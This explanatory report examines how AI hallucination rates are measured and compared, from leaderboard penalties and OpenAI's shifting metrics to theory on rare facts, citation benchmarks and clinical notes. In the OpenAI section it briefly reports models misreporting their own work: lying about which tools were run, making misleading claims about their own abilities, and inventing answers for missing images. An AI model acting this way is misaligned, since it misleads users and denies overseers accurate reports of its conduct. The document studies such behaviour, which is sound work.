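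Users of the leaderboard don't have to accept the firm's penalty. A hospital, for example, can use accuracy and the hallucination rate to work out the shares of right and wrong answers, then apply its own penalty. This is a good reason to publish both figures for every model. The calculation is only approximate, though, because it assumes that a model would give the same answers whatever the penalty. GPT-6 Astra might abstain more if the prompt included a three-point penalty for wrong answers. Testing this would require rerunning the quiz with different stated thresholds, as Kalai and colleagues propose.

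Jackson and colleagues also object that their index's penalty for wrong answers may be too harsh. A model that refused every question would have scored 0, placing it fourth among the 36 models at launch. They suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to 0.5. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of 0, beating the model that refused everything. They also point out that no model came close to refusing everything, since even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. The problem has also shrunk as models have improved, because a score of 0 is now far below those of the leading models. A drawback of the 0.5 penalty is that it would reward guesses that were only 34% likely to be right.

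A penalty also works only if a model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. If it assigns 95% probability to a false date, it will give that date under any of the penalties in the table above. Penalties can discourage low-confidence guesses, but they do little about confident errors, which may be harder for readers to notice.

It is also uncertain how much scoring rules affect what developers do. Kalai and colleagues think that adding a few hallucination tests will achieve little while the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has partly addressed this by including AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, the overall ranking of models that companies like to lead. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5, at high effort, had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%. By September 2026, still on the old version of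 the quiz, GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% and an accuracy of 63%. This change is consistent with the argument that scoring rules influence developers, but OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as complaints from customers. On version 1.1, the rate then rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The Intelligence Index also has an odd incentive. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination (1 minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. Since learning more can raise the hallucination rate, it can also lower the combined score. A model with Fable 5.1's results, 680 of 1,000 questions right and 220 wrong, gets about 8.4 points of its Intelligence Index from the quiz. If the model learned the answers to 50 of the questions it hadn't attempted and made no new errors, that contribution would fall to about 8.2. The net score doesn't have this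 flaw, because a new right answer always raises it.

### Law, health and other domains

A buyer who needs a model for one profession may learn more from results for that domain than from the overall ranking. Jackson and colleagues found that in November 2025 Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller model, came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

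These models are now old, so their rankings are not a sound basis for choosing between current ones. The general finding may well still hold, and the version 1.1 leaderboard still breaks scores down by domain. It colours each model's score according to how the other models did in the same domain. The colours therefore show which models are relatively strong in law, but not whether models as a group make more errors in law than in health. For anyone running the public questions on their own model, Jackson and colleagues warn that the original public sample of 600 was too small for reliable results by domain.

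Even within a domain, the questions may not match the work a model is used for. Most of them draw on English-language sources, many of them American or British, so a good score in law is weak evidence of accuracy on Brazilian law. Like Vectara's rate, the index also does not weight errors by severity. A model loses one point for naming the wrong Arkansas county in a farm case from 1963, and it would lose the same for giving a wrong filing deadline.

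## OpenAI's changing measures of factual error

OpenAI publishes its own figures for factual errors when it releases a model. It can base its test prompts on what people ask ChatGPT, so its results should be a better guide to everyday use than results from quiz or summary tests. But between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it changed both the prompts and the errors it counted. Its launch announcements also didn't always highlight the same measure as its system cards.

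### Two error rates for GPT-5

GPT-5 combined a fast model, gpt-5-main, with a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), researchers gave both models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing turned on. A grading model with web access extracted the factual claims from each response and looked for major and minor errors.

The card includes full grading instructions only for a similar test, which used public sets of questions. In that test, OpenAI's o3 model lists the relevant claims in a response as self-contained sentences, leaving out fiction and repetition. Other instances of o3 then take the claims in batches of ten, search the web and mark each one true, false or unsure. In OpenAI's example, two sentences about Barack Obama become six claims, including that he is an American politician and that he is an attorney. If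 the response had given the wrong dates for his presidency, one of the six claims, or 17%, would be wrong. A grader that split the same sentences into more claims would report a lower rate.

The table compares each GPT-5 model with its predecessor on the ChatGPT-style prompts. The first three columns of figures come from a chart in the card, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, and the last is calculated from them.

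| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

The calculation assumes that OpenAI pooled the claims from all the responses:

**incorrect claims per response = correct claims per response × incorrect share / (1 − incorrect share)**

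On average, a gpt-5-main response contains 5.9 × 0.096 / 0.904, or about 0.63, incorrect claims. A hundred responses therefore contain about 590 correct claims and 63 incorrect ones, but only 11 or 12 of the responses contain a major error. Most of the errors must be minor, or else several major ones tend to occur in the same response.

The chart doesn't show how many responses contain an error of any size. For gpt-5-main, the share must be between 12% and 63%. It would be about 48% if errors occurred at random among the claims, but errors probably cluster in answers to hard questions, which would make the share lower.

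The GPT-5 system card reports that gpt-5-main had a 26% lower rate of incorrect claims than GPT-4o and 44% fewer responses with a major error. OpenAI could have used either figure as its headline. Part of the larger reduction may be due to shorter answers. The new model made about 6.5 claims per response, compared with 7.8 for GPT-4o, so it had fewer chances to make a major error but also gave users fewer correct facts.

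The claim-level rate suits someone who plans to check an answer line by line, while the response-level rate is closer to the experience of someone who reads an answer and acts on it. The response-level rate also partly reflects severity, unlike the main scores from Vectara and Artificial Analysis, but OpenAI doesn't explain in its description of the test what makes an error major.

To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently assess claims that the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75% of the claims. OpenAI looked at the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, which is plausible for a model that can search the web for every claim. But the grader marked at most 13% of any model's claims as incorrect, so errors that people missed can't account for all of the 25% on which they disagreed. Either people also rejected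 many claims that the grader had accepted, or the claims in this check contained far more errors than usual.

### A hallucination rate of one half

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a hallucination rate of 49% for the August version of that model and 52% for the updated one. A reader comparing these figures with the 4.5% from August could have wrongly concluded that GPT-5 had become ten times worse.

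The 4.5% figure is for gpt-5-thinking, while the addendum covers GPT-5 Instant, the fast default model. The closest match in the August card is gpt-5-main, which had errors in 9.6% of its claims. The remaining fivefold gap comes from the addendum's use of a different test, SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. In the August card, gpt-5-main already had a hallucination rate of 47% on SimpleQA without web access.

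Each SimpleQA question asks for one fact, and gpt-5-main answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. An ordinary ChatGPT answer contains several claims, many of them easy to get right, and the model can look things up. It can therefore get about half of the SimpleQA questions wrong but only a tenth of its claims in conversation.

The size of the reported improvement also depends on which test is chosen. This table compares gpt-5-thinking with o3 on four measures from the August card. The biography figures come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

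| Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA questions, without web access | 46% | 40% | 13% |
| Incorrect claims, ChatGPT-style prompts | 12.7% | 4.5% | 65% |
| Responses with a major error, ChatGPT-style prompts | 22.0% | 4.8% | 78% |
| Incorrect claims in biographies, without web access | 24.2% | 3.7% | 85% |

With browsing, gpt-5-thinking's hallucination rate for biographies fell to 1.0%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The model's hallucination rates within a single system card range from about 1% to 40%. Its SimpleQA accuracy was 55%, against 54% for o3, so it had hardly improved at recalling isolated facts, and most of the gain was in longer answers.

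Models with similar accuracy on SimpleQA can also differ in how often they abstain. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and its predecessor, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly, but their hallucination rates were 26% and 75%. If those rates are shares of all the questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about 52% and o4-mini on about 1%.

### GPT-5.2 in the card, the launch post and the press

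For GPT-5.2, in December 2025, OpenAI kept both the claim-level and the response-level measures. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the reasoning version, GPT-5.2 Thinking, as "on par with" its predecessors or "slightly better". OpenAI was more upbeat in the launch post, where it said that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI explained in a note that the test used maximum reasoning effort and a search tool, and that the models used to detect errors could be wrong. It also noted that claim-level rates are far lower than response-level rates because most responses contain many claims.

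Press reports gave very different rates for the same models. Aigazine reported both of the card's measures. A blog post, *GPT‑5.2* (2025), repeated figures that Mashable had attributed to OpenAI's documentation.

| Reported rate | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims (Aigazine) | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Responses with a major error (Aigazine) | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
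| "Hallucinations" (Mashable) | 16.8% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

According to the blog post, GPT-5.2's rate was lower with browsing, so Mashable's figures presumably come from tests without it. They are probably also response-level rates. A reader who saw only the headline numbers could have concluded that GPT-5.2 hallucinates 0.8% or 10.9% of the time. The order of the older models also differs, since GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 in Aigazine's figures and better in Mashable's.

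Aigazine's figures make both of OpenAI's descriptions defensible. GPT-5.2 had about a third fewer responses with a major error than GPT-5.1, close to the 30% in the launch post. But it had only a fifth fewer than GPT-5, and the three models' rates were within three percentage points of each other.

The results for GPT-5 Thinking suggest that the test changed between August and December. In August, 4.5% of its claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses had a major error. By December, the share of incorrect claims had fallen to 1.1%, while the share of responses with a major error had risen to 7.3%. OpenAI cautions that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models, but an update to the model is unlikely to have moved the two rates so far in opposite directions. More likely, the grader was finding many more claims in each response. In August, the average response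 contained 7.5 claims, and there were about seven incorrect claims for every response with a major error. If that ratio still held in December, the average response would have contained about 47 claims.

Even a very low error rate per claim allows frequent errors in long answers. OpenAI reports a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in each of five fields, including law and tax. If 1% of claims were incorrect, legal answers of 50 claims each would average one error for every two answers.

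The GPT-5.2 card also reports a test on which the new model did worse than its predecessor. OpenAI removed images from prompts that asked about them and checked whether the model answered anyway. When the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 Thinking answered 88.8% of the time, up from 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. With looser instructions, the rates were 54% and 34.1%. OpenAI lists this test under deception and explains that the model prioritized following the format over abstaining. But an invented value for a missing chart is also a hallucination, and a company whose software requires numerical output might care more about this result than about the headline hallucination rate.

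Announcements for ChatGPT's later default models focused on relative reductions. GPT-5.3 Instant, in March 2026, had 26.8% fewer hallucinations with web search and 19.7% fewer without it, according to Catenaa's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Targets AI Hallucinations* (2026). In May, besides the 52.5% reduction on high-stakes prompts, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations users had flagged for factual errors, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*. A 52.5% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%, and the first would leave users with ten times as many errors.

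### Conversations that users had flagged

In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI tests factual accuracy on de-identified conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, instead of the representative prompts it used before. It checks whether the new model's response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones, especially at the fastest settings with the least reasoning.

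The flagged conversations are a challenge set, and OpenAI warns that error rates on them are not estimates of production rates. These error rates are also not comparable with GPT-5's response-level rate, which covered only major errors on typical prompts.

Improvements are easier to detect on a test set where the model often errs. If a model errs in 2% of ordinary responses, 1,000 responses will contain about 20 errors, and a fall to 15 could easily be chance. If it errs in 40% of flagged conversations, the same 25% reduction would be from 400 errors to 300 in 1,000 conversations, which is unlikely to be chance. Checking for the flagged error also shows developers whether they have fixed a problem that a user complained about.

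However, a conversation gets into the set only if the user noticed something wrong and reported it. Futurism described a Reddit user who found that GPT-5 had overstated the economic output of several countries by a factor of roughly two. It gave Poland's as more than $2 trillion, when the true figure was about $979 billion. Someone who knows the subject can spot an error of that size. If the figure had been only 5% too high, the user might well have accepted it, and the conversation would not have been included in a set like this one.

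Suppose an old model makes 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, and users flag 30 of the obvious errors and one of the subtle ones. A new model makes half as many obvious errors and just as many subtle ones. On the 31 flagged conversations, the new model would make about 16 errors, a reduction of 48%. Total errors would fall by only 30%, from 100 to 70. The errors users miss, which are the most likely to do harm, would fall by 22%, from 69 to 54.

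Testing on earlier models' mistakes also gives a new model an advantage. Two models might each be wrong on 10% of questions, with unrelated errors. If a tester keeps only the questions the first model got wrong, that model will score very badly, while the second will be wrong on only about 10% of them. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect elsewhere in the Astra card. It expected older models to do badly on a test of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, because these were written to defeat earlier models. How much this affects the factual test depends on which models' conversations are in the set, and OpenAI says only that they came from "prior models".

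To measure deception in real use, OpenAI ran automated monitors over large samples of pre-release traffic and found that GPT-5.2 was deceptive 1.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. These figures are closer to production rates than the flagged-conversation results are. They aren't hallucination rates, though, because OpenAI's definition of deception included other behaviour as well as fabricated facts and citations, such as lying about which tools the model had run.

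### The 4.2% in the GPT-6 Astra launch post

Under "Alignment", OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. The 4.2% seems to measure something different from gpt-5-thinking's 4.5%. The post describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which tests for misleading claims by a model about its own abilities, and reports that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make them. That matches the ratio of 12.2% to 4.2%. A model could do well on this test and still make other factual errors, such as getting the date of a treaty wrong.

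The figure also changed around the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post for Fortune and described the figure simply as Astra's hallucination rate. It was 4.2% in the early copies on 3 September. By 5:20 that afternoon it was 2%, and Sol's rate had fallen from 12.2% to 9.4%. Both had returned to their original values by the time Forlini's article appeared the next day. With the lower figures, Sol's rate was nearly five times Astra's, compared with about three times with the original ones.

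OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. That variation is large relative to a rate of 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives barely any details of the hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. With 500 items, 4.2% would be 21 failures, and chance alone would give a margin of error of nearly two percentage points. With 5,000 items, the margin would be about half a point, and a fall to 2% would need an explanation other than chance.

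Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores had moved so close to a launch, because developers are often still settling the model version and the grading setup. He would like companies to report what changed in the test when they revise a published score.

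## Errors concentrated in rare and seldom checked facts

A model can have a low average error rate and still often be wrong about some subjects. Suppose 95% of the questions people ask it concern common facts, on which it errs 1% of the time, and the other 5% concern rare facts, on which it errs 40% of the time. Its average error rate is about 3%.

| | Common facts | Rare facts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
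| Questions | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Wrong answers | 95 | 200 | 295 |
| Error rate | 1% | 40% | about 3% |

About two thirds of the errors fall on the twentieth of questions that concern rare facts. The average error rate therefore depends on who is asking, and a local historian who asked about rare facts half the time would get wrong answers from the same model to about 20% of questions. A tester who spot-checked 200 typical questions would see only about ten on rare facts, too few to tell an error rate of 40% from one of 20%.

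This example uses invented numbers, but since 2022 researchers have repeatedly found that models do worse on *long-tail knowledge*, the many facts that each appear rarely in training text.

### Early studies of rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues measured how rare a fact was by counting the documents in models' training text that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about Marie Curie's birthplace, they would count the documents that mention both Curie and Warsaw. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents, and the researchers found evidence that the relationship was causal.

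Larger models learned more rare facts. Even so, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that the models of the time, which had up to about 176 billion parameters, would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text. Giving a model relevant documents to read made it less dependent on what it had learned in training.

Outsiders usually can't search a developer's training text, so later tests used an entity's popularity as a stand-in for how often it appears there. PopQA, by Mallen and colleagues, has about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, according to *PretrainRL* (2026). Researchers often use only its long-tail part, which *KARLA* (2026) describes as 1,399 entities with fewer than 100 weekly Wikipedia views. Head-to-Tail has 18,000 questions and sorts entities by page views or by how much information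 a database holds on them. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) cites Kandpal and Mallen as showing that an entity's popularity correlates strongly with how well models answer questions about it.

Tests built from Wikipedia or Wikidata leave out anything too obscure to appear there. WildHallucinations, a 2024 test, also covered entities without Wikipedia pages, and models hallucinated more about those entities, according to *HalluHard* (Fan and colleagues, 2026).

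### The theorem on facts seen once

Some facts follow no pattern, so nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, whereas a person who knows English spelling can often spell an unfamiliar word. Adam Kalai of OpenAI and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

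*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a calibrated model must get facts of this kind wrong at a minimum rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, just as a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain.

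Facts that appear only once in the training text matter because they indicate how many facts are missing from it. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that if one statement is removed from the text at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else equals the share of statements whose fact appears only once. A new question is much like the removed statement, so the chance that it concerns a missing fact is about the same. The model may well have memorised the facts that appear once, and its unavoidable errors are on the missing ones.

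The 2023 proof left out questions and the option of answering "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) adds both. Its theorem applies to a *base model*, which has learned to predict text but has not had the further training that turns it into a chatbot. With a probability of at least 99%,

**error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

The table explains each term using an imaginary training set of 100 million statements about birthdays. For 20 million of them, the person's birthday appears nowhere else in the set.

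| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of training examples | 100 million |
| s | *Singleton rate*: the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N | 20% |
| m | Smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question | 364 |
| 2/m | Allowance for the limited choice of wrong answers | 0.5 percentage points |
| (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Allowance for chance in which facts the training set contains | 1.5 percentage points |
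| δ | Miscalibration | 0 (assumed) |

δ is calculated from all question-answer pairs to which the model gives a probability above 1/m. It is the difference between how often the model produces such pairs and how often they occur in real text.

The minimum error rate in the example is 20 − 0.5 − 1.5, or about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model would err on no more than about 20.1% of questions in this setting, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum. The minimum is much lower for smaller training sets. With 1 million statements, the allowance for chance is nearly 12 points and the minimum drops to about 8%. With fewer than about 300,000, the minimum drops below zero, so the theorem no longer rules out any error rate.

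The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people. If 20 million of 100 million statements give birthdays that appear only once, and the other 80 million are about 2 million famous people, with 40 statements each, then the singleton rate is 20%, but 91% of the people (20 million of 22 million) have a birthday that appears only once. The theorem's error rate also gives more weight to people who come up often, so it can be fairly low even though the model has learned almost nothing about most people.

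### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, that every option is equally likely to be correct, and that the answers to different questions are independent. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and states each fact in only one way. Real text breaks the last two assumptions, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to raise error rates further.

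They also assume that users ask about each fact as often as it appears in training. They call this assumption unrealistic and again expect more errors when it doesn't hold. But a product whose users ask mostly about famous people could have a lower error rate than the theorem's minimum.

The 2023 result also requires that no unseen statement be much more likely to be true than the others. *Innovation* (2026) adds that the 2023 bound becomes vacuous when the training set is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it.

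Calibration is the assumption most likely to fail in a finished product. Training a base model pushes δ towards zero, because a systematically overconfident model could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can undo this. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions at first, but less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers. If a chatbot had a δ of 15 percentage points in the birthday example, the minimum error rate would be only about 3%.

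A model can therefore avoid these errors, and Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their example is a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense. Abstentions in the training text also lower the minimum error rate. If half of the 20 million one-off statements were "I don't know" instead of a date, the singleton rate would be 10%. Chatbots still guess partly because most tests give no credit for abstaining.

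*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* argues that the result justifies having a model retrieve facts from a database while it writes, even one built only from its training text. Such a database would add no new facts, but it could presumably help the model distinguish what it had read from what it was making up. A web search can also find facts missing from the training text. If the search finds nothing, the model must still guess or abstain.

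Some errors have causes other than rarity. DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three in all ten attempts, when the word contains one. Models also repeat popular misconceptions because these appear often in training text. Mistakes like these would belong in the column for common facts in the opening example.

### How far newer models have narrowed the gap

The theorem concerns facts that a model never saw. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests that such facts now account for only a minority of the strongest models' errors. It tested 13 models and separated facts a model had not stored from facts it had stored but failed to recall. Frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts in the test. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when answering directly, but only 11–12% when reasoning first. Among smaller models, increasing size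 from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts not stored from 85% to 23%.

The gap between common and rare subjects has not disappeared, though. *CommonWhy* (2026) tested models on questions that asked them to explain causes involving particular people, places and things. It used the same common-sense rules for well-known and obscure entities, so only popularity differed. Models did worse on the obscure ones. Even when a model reached the right answer, its explanation sometimes contained false statements, more often for obscure entities. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, similarly conclude from a review of earlier work that larger models perform better on average but still fail on rarely mentioned facts.

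One recent result conflicts with the view that errors concentrate in rare facts. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 entities into three equal groups by how many statements Wikidata has about each, then measured how many of a model's own statements about them were correct.

| Popularity of the entity | GPT-5.4, incorrect statements | DeepSeek V3.2, incorrect statements |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 31% | 63% |
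| Medium | 36% | 57% |
| High | 38% | 52% |

DeepSeek V3.2 made fewer errors about popular entities than about less popular ones, as the older studies would predict, but GPT-5.4 made more. GPT-5.4 also covered more of the known facts about the most popular group, 47% compared with 34% for the other two. It may have given more detail about famous subjects, including obscure details. Few documents record what Napoleon paid for a particular horse, for example. An entity's popularity is therefore only a rough guide to how rare a fact about it is.

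Web search has made the biggest difference on short questions. GPT-5's reasoning version answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory and 95.1% with search, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. The article adds that about 3% of the test's reference answers may be wrong, so there is little room left for improvement. Obscure subjects are still useful for testing search because models can't rely on memory for them, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes them in its search test for that reason.

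### HalluHard

Search helps much less on HalluHard, a benchmark that researchers in Switzerland and Germany released in February 2026. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test must cite a source for every factual claim.

For each of the first three fields, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions and checked up to five claims from every response. GPT-5-mini, with tools for searching the web and reading full documents, judged whether each cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. The standard is strict. Under the instructions for legal cases, a claim fails if the source only partly supports it, or if the citation has the wrong year, even if the claim itself is true.

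The programming rate has a different denominator because the judge assessed whole responses. A response counted as hallucinated if it contained even one invented package, wrong installation step or misused function. The table shows some of the launch results.

| Model | Average | Programming | Medical guidelines | Research | Legal cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% |
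| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 50.3% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 52.8% |

The best result, 30.2%, is an average of three per-claim rates and one per-response rate on a challenge set. It does not mean that the model gave incorrect information in nearly a third of all cases, as The Decoder described it. The models tested all date from 2025, so the figures are also a poor guide to current models.

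The comparisons within the table are more informative. Search cut Opus 4.5's rate by about two thirds in research and medicine, but its rate in programming rose slightly. GPT-5.2 Thinking improved in every field except law.

The programming results also fit the pattern of more errors on rarer material. GPT-5 hallucinated in 28.7% of its responses about Python, one of the most widely used languages, and in 62.0% of those about Elixir, which far fewer people use. The gap was much smaller for the stronger models, such as Opus 4.5, whose rates were 20.0% and 23.3%. With about 150 responses per language, that difference could easily be chance.

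In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions. Some were about real but obscure things, such as paintings from local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations, and others were about paintings and papers the researchers had made up. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and give false answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a model's training data usually contains traces of an obscure item, enough to make a guess worthwhile, but none of an invented one. If so, a developer who tests a model with invented items will overestimate how often it abstains on obscure real ones.

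### MonperrusBench

When a model makes an error about a little-known person, sometimes only that person is certain to notice it. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked every answer against his own life. He is a software researcher who describes himself as not widely known, and he knows of nobody else with his name. He ran the models without a web interface between April 2025 and February 2026.

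The paper gives the number of models as 29, but its full table lists 33. Thirteen of the 33 made no errors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models did not always make fewer errors. Gemini 3 Pro made four, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash made none. xAI's Grok 4 made nine, and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b made at least ten.

Most of the errors would look plausible to a stranger. Models dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008, gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981, and placed him at McGill University for postdoctoral work he did in Darmstadt. One model credited him with a tool his former students had built. A determined reader could check some of these details, such as the date of the doctorate, but would need a reason to look.

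Monperrus calls this a test of hallucination rates but reports error counts without dividing them by the number of claims. That matters because the longest response was eight times as long as the shortest. GPT-5-nano wrote the shortest and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote the longest and made the most. Qwen3-235B replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name, which Monperrus accepts as correct but unhelpful. The test asked one question about one person, so a difference of two or three errors is weak evidence of which model makes the fewest. The test is better evidence of what errors about obscure people look like.

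He also tried using models as judges, giving them a list of the false statements he had already identified. Gemini 3 Pro found 87.5% of the errors, and almost all its flags were correct. GPT-4o mini found 34%, and about three quarters of its flags were wrong. No judge could find an error that wasn't on the list, so the method still depends on someone who already knows the facts.

### Whether anyone checks

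These studies measured how often models err on rare facts, but not how often users check those facts. The idea that users check rare facts less often is inferred mostly from how hard they are to check. For HalluHard, two postgraduate students each verified just over 120 claims about research papers in around ten hours, or about five minutes per claim. Few users would spend that long on every sentence of a chatbot's answer.

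Search may also fail to remove the errors that take longest to check. On research questions, Fan and colleagues measured one rate for claims with a missing or wrongly cited source and another for claims that the source didn't support. The judge counted every claim with a bad citation as unsupported too, so subtracting the first rate from the second gives the share of claims that cited a real source but misreported it.

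| Model | Bad citation | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | about 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | about 23% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | about 46% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | about 45% |

A reader can often spot an invented paper by searching for its title, but has to read a real paper to find out whether it supports the claim. Giving both models search removed most of their bad citations. It halved the number of misreported sources for Opus 4.5 but hardly changed it for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Misreporting persisted partly because the models couldn't open PDF files from their search results. The judge is also less reliable at detecting misreporting. Its decisions matched the students' 88% of the time on whether a source supported the claim, compared with 97% on whether the source was real.

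Rare facts may not always get less checking than common ones. People who ask about an obscure subject often know something about it, as Monperrus did. Readers may also question an unfamiliar name but accept a claim that sounds familiar. Some professions require checks, although lawyers have filed documents citing cases that don't exist.

The opening example shows how much the result depends on which errors readers catch. If they catch half of the 95 errors about common facts but only a tenth of the 200 about rare ones, about 228 errors go uncaught, and 79% of those concern rare facts. If the people asking about rare facts are mostly experts, and readers catch 70% of the errors about rare facts but only 20% of those about common ones, 136 go uncaught and 44% concern rare facts. To find out which case is closer to reality, researchers could give users answers containing known errors of both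 kinds and count how many of each they catch.

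## Clinical notes and transcripts graded by severity

Some medical researchers have asked doctors to grade models' errors by the harm they could do if nobody caught them, but such grading is still uncommon. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation found only one that analysed the risks to patients. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%.

### Errors in model-written notes

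In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of medical consultations, most of them mock primary care appointments. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which was developing a note-writing product. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, mostly to compare prompts.

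Fifty doctors checked the resulting 450 notes. Two doctors went through each note sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. A *hallucination* was a sentence in the note that the transcript didn't support. An *omission* was a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that was missing from the note. Either kind of error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

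| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | about 19 | about 64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm, which is true per error, but the notes had nine times as many omissions as hallucinations and more than three times as many major ones. The headline rates obscure this because the hallucination rate is a share of note sentences and the omission rate is a share of transcript sentences. An average transcript had 110 sentences and an average note only 29. Many transcript sentences were presumably small talk or repetition that a good note should leave out, so the omission rate would be higher as a share of the relevant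 sentences.

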